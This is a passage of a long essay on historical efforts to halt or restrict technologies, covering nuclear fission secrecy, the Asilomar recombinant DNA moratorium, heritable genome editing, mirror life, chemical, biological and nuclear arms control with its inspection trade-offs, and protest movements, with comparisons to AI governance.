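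The most valuable secret was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him too. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

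In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a result that was a step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Their colleagues protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. It let harmless papers through and held back the rest, planning to have them printed later with their original dates.

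Physicists kept to this second arrangement until the state took it over. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that self-censorship turned into military secrecy in stages between 1939 and 1943. The scientists who started it expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent. They also lost control of the technology. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022) reviews a report on how Szilard and other scientists later failed to influence decisions about the bomb, including whether to use it.

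Weart thought that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI concluded more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but that Mertz grew uneasy and gave up the project. Berg talked to colleagues and decided not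 to go ahead.

Two years later, other researchers found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms. Worried scientists wrote to the American National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The other combined such DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

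The moratorium lasted about seven months. Nobody enforced it, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. It ended in February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and recommended that the work resume under four levels of precaution, depending on an experiment's risk. They also identified a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The precautions included physical barriers and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that were not expected to survive outside a laboratory, although the bacteria later proved hardier than scientists had believed.

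The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 few limits on research remained.

The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known this in 1975. Grace noted that a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify caution, so the participants weren't necessarily wrong to stop. She was less sure that their rules would have been adequate for an extreme danger. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. This would prevent half the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.

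Historians and some participants have also criticised the conference for what it left out. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants considered only experiments they wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and misuse. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* identifies biological weapons as one of the most significant and least studied gaps. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore answered that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may well be right that a broader meeting would have reached no agreement, but if so, Asilomar is a poor model for a technology whose main dangers are deliberate misuse or its effects on society.

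The participants also had a lot at stake. Many wanted to regulate their own work before politicians did. They tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have done the same. The organisers edited the final statement after the participants had voted on it, and declined to publish a dissenting group's view at length. Fear of lawsuits helped too. On the last night, a law professor alarmed many participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their research harmed someone. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists present recalled that their job was to make the scientists aware of how severe the sanctions would be.

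Some participants were already thinking about profit. Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew of the plan. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, founded Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. But commercial pressure didn't always work against regulation. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that biotechnology companies around Boston welcomed local laws because they made business more predictable, and that these laws multiplied even as fears receded.

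Asilomar shows that scientists will observe a short moratorium and accept lasting rules when they expect to resume their work. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a field for good. Grace thought the participants could have postponed more experiments if the dangers had looked worse, but she couldn't tell whether they would have halted much of their research on suspicion alone.

### Heritable genome editing

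Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical in the 2010s. In 2015 a group of scientists including Berg and Baltimore urged their colleagues not to attempt it in patients, and an international summit followed. The halt applied to pregnancies, but laboratories in several countries continued to edit embryos for research.

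In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the American national academies as one reason for thinking he could proceed. In a December 2018 opinion piece, a writer for the Genetic Literacy Project disputed this reading but thought expert reports had "left the door too open". A halt that lasts until researchers meet certain conditions needs someone to judge whether they have met them. The NIH could do that for American scientists after Asilomar, but He Jiankui decided for himself whether he had met the conditions.

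*The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), which summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, reports that the Chinese government changed the law and that He Jiankui served three years in prison. He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without the government's support. *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing* (Wang, 2024) reports that China's July 2024 ethical guideline forbids altering embryos for reproduction and any clinical research on heritable editing. The United States, countries across Europe and much of the rest of the world also ban the practice, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. The American ban is less secure than it sounds because it depends on a provision Congress has attached to yearly spending bills since 2015.

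Scientists have disagreed about how firm the halt should be. After the twins' birth, several prominent researchers proposed an international agreement to prohibit such pregnancies until certain conditions were met. The NIH director backed them, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes a divided field. When the World Health Organization later published recommendations, BioEdge's *WHO gives in-principle endorsement to human genome editing* interprets them as accepting the idea of genome editing under strict regulation.

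In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) and two other organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of medical uses and the absence of ethical agreement. *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025) repeated the call that November because of commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. These organisations have their own reasons to distance themselves from heritable editing, since they represent people who use gene therapy to treat existing patients, and another scandal could harm that work.

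The norm didn't stop He Jiankui, but it did affect what happened to him, and governments responded by tightening the rules. Anyone who follows him now has to expect prison or disgrace. The halt could survive this breach because the harm fell on a few children and their descendants.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Almost all natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, and the viruses that infect bacteria, recognise their targets partly by shape, so mirror bacteria might escape them and spread through people, animals and plants.

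Nobody has made mirror bacteria. They became a favourite idea of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists who met in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024 a large international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making them. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even under the strictest containment, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post published at the time, reports that many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed the warning.

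In AAI (2025), a report by the American Association of Immunologists, a critic said that the warning about mirror bacteria neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work against them. Settling the question by experiment would require building a mirror bacterium, which the scientists wanted nobody to do. Researchers can still learn something by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

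Scientists and advisory bodies have since gone further than funders. In February 2025, participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which describes these steps, quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

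More than 150 experts discussed the risks of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the synthetic biologist John Glass called for laws against making mirror organisms, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. In October, congressional staff and scientists met in Washington and discussed how to govern the science rather than whether anyone should do it, according to University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. In 2026 diplomats and scientists were still discussing when to regulate a danger that is "serious in theory but distant in practice", as an organiser put it in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

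These are mostly statements, recommendations and guidance, which a determined laboratory could ignore. They also don't settle which research should stop. A living mirror cell is easy to define, but the steps towards it have legitimate uses. Mirror proteins may make good drugs because they last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and someone could combine the two lines of work. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts.

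Mirror life is still the closest current example of researchers giving up a technology before it exists. It also fits Grace's argument that people who understand that a technology would probably kill them have little reason to build it. But the project the researchers gave up was poorly funded and, by the estimate in the December 2024 post, decades from success. Their decision will be harder to maintain if the last steps become cheap.

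### Why some halts lasted longer than others

Loke found that scientists and companies were more likely to control their own work when the danger was obvious, the field was small, governments threatened to intervene, and journals, large customers or eminent scientists supported the effort. These findings are tentative because Loke spent only an hour or two on each candidate before choosing the six cases. The four halts described here also differed in how much money was at stake and how clearly people could define the forbidden work.

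| Halt | Who could do the work | Who could enforce the halt | Commercial prospects | Forbidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | A few laboratories | Journal editors | Nuclear power, some years away | Publishing sensitive results, which were hard to recognise |
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing field | Mainly the NIH, after the moratorium | Insulin and other drugs within a few years | Listed types of experiment |
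| Heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Governments and courts | A growing number of interested companies | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Mainly funders | Drugs from mirror molecules, but none from mirror bacteria | Making a living mirror cell, with earlier steps in dispute |

A small field makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. In early 1939 only two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the crucial neutron experiments. Joliot, in Paris, was in much the same position as a developer in the two-player game described earlier. He published because he expected his rivals to publish, although the New York group was holding its papers back. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have given him more reason to trust them, but he had only a letter from Szilard and a telegram from one of Szilard's friends.

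Heritable editing has the opposite pattern. Many more people could attempt it, but starting a pregnancy is a clear act that a court can punish, and one breach doesn't make the next any easier to excuse. By contrast, every physicist who read Joliot's neutron count could use it, and its publication was hard to undo. The escape of a mirror bacterium would be even harder to undo. A halt on mirror life therefore has to be far more reliable than the one on heritable editing, which has already failed at least once.

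Governments usually take over rules that scientists start, as Loke noted, but they don't always strengthen them. After makers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, the American health department issued guidance weaker than either of the industry's standards.

Money affected all three older cases. Joliot's team worried about funding for nuclear power, Stanford applied for its patent during the moratorium, and companies are now interested in editing embryos. Berg believed the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA research, and he advised scientists to reach an agreement with the public before companies become involved. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did so before anyone had a product to sell, but drug developers already have a reason to improve the tools for making mirror molecules.

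## Weapons bans and why some held

The scientists who met at Asilomar could rely on the NIH to enforce their rules. States have no higher authority to enforce a weapons ban, and a state that gives up a weapon risks defeat by a rival that keeps it. Even so, governments have agreed to restrict many weapons, and a few of these agreements have lasted for generations.

Some of these agreements restrict countries much more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort them by the stage at which they apply, from developing a weapon to using it. Non-proliferation agreements are meant to stop the underlying technology from spreading. Bans let countries have the technology but forbid them to make or store the weapon. Other agreements limit how many weapons a country may own, or restrict only how armies use them. Bans and non-proliferation agreements come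 closest to relinquishment. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control of any kind as the exception, and they count an agreement as a success only if states actually hold back.

### What makes a weapon easy to give up

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible. Governments judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and the risk of provoking a war. Military value matters most, and governments lost little of it by banning weapons that leave glass in the body that X-rays can't detect, because an ordinary bullet disables a soldier just as well.

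Whether a weapons ban is feasible depends on whether the rule is clear, whether militaries can follow it in combat, whether each side can check on the other, and how many countries have to agree. "No gas" is a rule anyone can understand. The rules on submarines between the world wars were also clear, but captains could hardly follow them, because getting a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship meant giving up the concealment that made a submarine useful.

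Military value is hard to test as an explanation for why some bans held, because people usually judge a weapon's value after they know whether it was abandoned. If an army dropped a weapon, they can easily conclude that it was never much use. A fair test needs evidence of what commanders thought the weapon was worth before they gave it up.

### The inspection trade-off

Two rivals that each build a hundred bombers may end up no safer than if neither had built any, and both have paid for the bombers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to stop because inspectors sent to check for cheating would also see other things, such as where an air base is weakly defended. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter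 cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or rearm.

An example with invented numbers shows how these two requirements interact. Suppose country B promises not to build a certain missile, and country A sends inspectors. B gains 10 if it cheats undetected, and loses 20 if A catches it and retaliates. B will keep its promise if the chance of getting caught is at least one in three. If each visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding the missile, *n* visits find it with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Three visits give 27 per cent and four give 34 per cent, so A needs at least four.

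Each visit also gives A military information worth 0.5 to A if A breaks the agreement. The agreement is worth 6 to A, so after more than 12 visits A would do better by breaking it. B will therefore refuse to allow more than 12. Any number from 4 to 12 satisfies both countries.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this range is wider for some technologies than for others. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a factory for armed drones may look just like one for harmless drones. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products. In the example, poor distinguishability might reduce the chance of detection to 5 per cent a visit, and high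 integration might raise the value of what A learns to 1.5 a visit.

| | Inspectors learn little else | Inspectors learn a lot else |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | 4 to 12 visits | Exactly 4 visits |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | 8 to 12 visits | No number works |

If satellites and spies already give country A a one-in-three chance of catching country B hiding a missile, the countries need no inspections. If the missile would be decisive, so that B gains 40 by hiding it, the chance of detection must be two in three, which takes 11 visits even when the missile is easy to recognise. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

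The example also assumes that A punishes every violation it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiations. If B expected A to overlook half the violations it found, A would again need 11 visits to deter B, and adding more visits wouldn't make A more willing to punish violations.

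### Testing the trade-off

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 military technologies, treating some as more than one case because their characteristics changed over time. In five cases, military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology was highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Governments reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and Vaynman and Volpe consider that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, badly flawed. They expect military AI to join this group.

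Space technology is their best evidence because it changed groups. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armies and companies used satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much. Superpower relations also worsened in these years, but the first talks had stalled over the American space shuttle before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

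The sample is weaker elsewhere. The finding that agreements are easiest for technologies that are both easy to recognise and narrowly used rests on only two cases. It is also unclear whether any government badly wanted to ban military motor vehicles, so the absence of a treaty on them is weak evidence about inspections.

Coe and Vaynman studied fewer cases in more depth. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build in the open. The same governments couldn't agree to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

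After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed to search presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam Hussein lived in those palaces, and the security office that concealed his weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. He had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security. That is doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no active programme, and the United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman could reply that only permanent inspections would have reassured Washington.

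### Chemical weapons

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Masks soon made it less effective, and a change of wind could blow it back on the side that released it. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. Vaynman and Volpe point out that battlefield use was the easiest part to observe. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but none of them used it in battle against the others.

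This restraint may have come from moral revulsion, fear of retaliation, or gas's limited value against troops with masks. The record of violations supports the last two explanations. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. Most of the victims had poor protection and little ability to respond in kind. Scharre and Lamberth likewise think that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

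Revulsion at gas probably had some effect apart from the fear of retaliation. American planners considered using gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it might have worked well, and Japan had little ability to retaliate. The United States still didn't use it. Governments that use gas usually deny it, which they would have no reason to do if nobody cared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession, with international inspectors to check compliance. It is one of only two major agreements outside the nuclear field since 1945 to require verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The other, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had few military uses, so inspections revealed little about a country's other forces. Most of the resistance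 came from chemical companies, which wanted the inspection rules to protect their trade secrets.

In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. The convention remains in force, with 193 members, but it has been much better at eliminating large arsenals than at preventing small or secret attacks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine. Russia denied both charges.

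### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon decided to end the American biological weapons programme, a decision Joy cited as a precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Soviet Union seems to have run the programme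 partly because it mistakenly believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected this belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

Inspections would also have been difficult. Germs are microscopic, and the equipment that grows them for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down after a few years in a dispute over access to military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and would endanger military and commercial secrets, which are the two problems in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The convention remains in force without inspectors.

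The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but only the United States complied. American leaders had already decided they didn't need biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, so they gave up little by signing. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but wanted biological ones anyway. An unverified ban can therefore formalize a decision that a government has already made, but this one did little to restrain a government that still wanted the weapons.

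### Radiological weapons

Governments have also dropped weapons that no treaty banned, such as the radioactive "death dust" in Maas's catalogue. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested radiological weapons in the years after the Second World War and then lost interest. In 1979 they jointly proposed a treaty to ban them. Other countries never agreed to it, but neither superpower returned to the weapons.

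Low military value is the most likely explanation here, and, unusually, there is evidence for it from before the decision. Both countries tested the weapon and found serious drawbacks. The most intensely radioactive materials decay quickly in storage and endanger the people who handle them. Both countries also soon had plenty of nuclear bombs. Scharre and Lamberth observe that rivals sometimes restrain themselves by tacit agreement, but here each country may have reached the same conclusion on its own. Death dust shows that people can abandon a frightening weapon after they have begun to develop it, but it does not show that they will abandon one they still want.

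### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are a harder test for bans because their military value was clear. In 1946 the United States, the only country that had them, officially proposed to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race after the war. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed a detailed plan for international control. The plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

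The government chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to a new United Nations commission. He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech on 14 June, he described the decision as one "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his version, the United States would surrender its bombs only once the control system was working. A few days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying all atomic weapons first.

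Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Soviet leaders would have had to open a secretive country to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they knew whether the Soviet Union was building its own. This fits the inspection trade-off well. But Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had given up hope. Better inspection terms would probably not have saved the plan.

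The talks had failed by the end of 1946. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes what followed. The Soviets first tested a bomb in 1949, the commission ended in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was created in 1957.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case, and focus instead on how the people involved behaved. They were struck that such a radical proposal became official policy, which happened partly because hard-headed officials supported it, some of them cynically. They also list reasons why AI may be different, including the leading role of private companies in AI and the fact that, when the proposal was made, the world had already seen what an atomic bomb does to a city.

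### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The main treaty against their spread, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, lets the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

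Vaynman and Volpe explain why so many countries accepted nuclear inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a satellite photograph can't show which it is doing. But a nuclear plant is usually isolated from other industries and from the army, so an inspector learns little else there. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they didn't expect inspectors to discover much about their army, and they saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they weren't building a bomb. The treaty also kept inspections manageable by permitting enrichment and forbidding only weapons.

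Inspections made the treaty workable, but they don't explain why countries wanted it. Many scholars credit the superpowers, which both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading and pressed other countries to join. That makes the treaty a better example of strong countries restraining weaker ones than of self-restraint.

### Counting abandoned nuclear programmes

Maas claims that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The total varies because a programme has no obvious starting point. Political scientists commonly distinguish countries that explored nuclear weapons, for example by commissioning a study, from those that pursued them with an organised effort and those that acquired them. The total is higher if it includes countries that only explored the idea, or Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991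 and gave them up.

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed it, and South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs. If the total is 31, then 21 countries, or 68 per cent, stopped before they had a bomb. If it is 38, then 28 did, or 74 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the number that gave up, because they include any country, such as Iran, whose intentions are still in dispute.

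The success rate depends heavily on which countries are counted. If only 18 of these countries ever made an organised effort to get the bomb, then ten of them, or 56 per cent, succeeded. It would then be true both that most countries that thought about the bomb gave it up and that most that really tried got one.

Countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons for different reasons. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop, and could threaten to withdraw its protection. War and inspectors ended Iraq's programme. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. Protest contributed to Sweden's decision, and in Kazakhstan it helped to close a Soviet test site.

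South Africa is the most striking case because it gave up working nuclear weapons. Its government built them when it felt threatened by Soviet and Cuban forces in the region, and dismantled them as that threat receded and white rule was ending. Few of these countries gave up the bomb mainly because they thought it too dangerous for anyone to have. But they did give up something of great military value, whereas most chemical and radiological disarmament involved less valuable weapons.

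### Races based on mistakes

Some of the pressure to build weapons came from mistaken beliefs about what rivals were doing. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, and a co-author made this argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). One of their examples is the American atomic bomb project, which Szilard and many of his colleagues supported because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942, Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a major effort. The American project was still growing, and in 1944 it used 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output.

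The other example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who advised the government on nuclear war, and most of his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack. They therefore supported a rapid American build-up. In 1961 a secret intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The American army and navy had doubted the gap, but other officials had dismissed their doubts.

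Belfield and his co-author think the physicists were right to support the project in 1942, given what they knew, and that better intelligence could have delayed the bomb. It is uncertain how long the delay would have been. Soviet scientists relied on stolen American secrets, as Belfield and his co-author point out, and Zaidi and Dafoe add that the bombing of Japan led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project. Without the stolen secrets or the bombing, a Soviet bomb would probably have come later. But physicists everywhere knew by 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and the Cold War would have given both sides a reason to build one.

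Two well-chosen examples can't show how often fears of a race are mistaken. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. Most American analysts, for example, expected the first Soviet atomic test several years later than it came. Better information would sometimes show that a race is real.

The projects also continued after the mistakes became known. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, he left the American project, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. The United States went on building missiles after 1961. By then, each project had budgets, staff and new purposes that didn't depend on the original fear. Checking whether a rival is really racing is therefore most useful before a large project begins.

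### The end of the missile limits

The reconnaissance satellites that disproved the missile gap also made it easier to limit missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Americans insisted on inspections and the Soviets refused. In 1972 they agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on how the rockets changed. In the early 1960s satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the same rockets and sites served both the space programme and the military. By 1971 the Soviets kept military missiles in underground silos and launched larger, quite different rockets into space, so analysts could tell the two apart in photographs. The explanations are compatible, because better satellites would have helped little if military and space rockets had still looked the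 same.

Medium-range missiles were harder to monitor because the superpowers moved them on trucks. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. In the treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to more limited inspections, including a sensor outside one Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The politics had also changed, because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

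Politics can also end agreements whose verification works. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the 1987 treaty among several that governments have since abandoned. It also reports that in 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries had extended New START for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026. The title of a March 2026 Atlantic Council brief, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), said that New START "might be dead" but that legally binding arms control was not.

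Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problem of verification matters only once both sides are willing in principle to make a deal, and that they don't seem to be. The lapsed agreements mostly limited weapons that the United States and Russia still wanted. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation have lasted longer, and most of their members had either decided they could manage without the weapons or never had them.

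## Protest as a cause of restraint

Some governments gave up a technology only after their citizens had campaigned against it. The effect of these campaigns is hard to judge because the governments usually had other reasons too. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest had influenced a series of decisions, to learn whether protests against AI might work. He disclosed that he had taken part in several protests against AI.

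### How Harrison chose his cases

Harrison was answering Suleyman's claim that general-purpose technologies always spread. He looked for technologies that resembled AI in what drove their development and in why people wanted to stop them. The drivers he compared included the kind of organisation developing the technology and how much money, military advantage or scientific interest it offered. Among the motives for stopping it, he considered whether people feared a future catastrophe and whether an accident had already shown the danger. Each case also needed a protest movement that might have affected the outcome, and he counted open letters and consumer boycotts as protest, as well as marches.

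These criteria excluded some well-known cancellations. The United States Senate stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after more than 30 groups lobbied against it. Harrison left this case out because the plane's cost and technical problems may have mattered more than the lobbying.

He spent only a few hours on each case, apart from a longer study of genetically modified (GM) crops, and warned that he might have misread the history. He did misread it in places, writing, for example, that Italy had never introduced nuclear power, when it had introduced it and later given it up.

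### What the estimates measure

Harrison gave each estimate as a range of percentage points. The table's last column lists other likely causes, most of which he also discussed.

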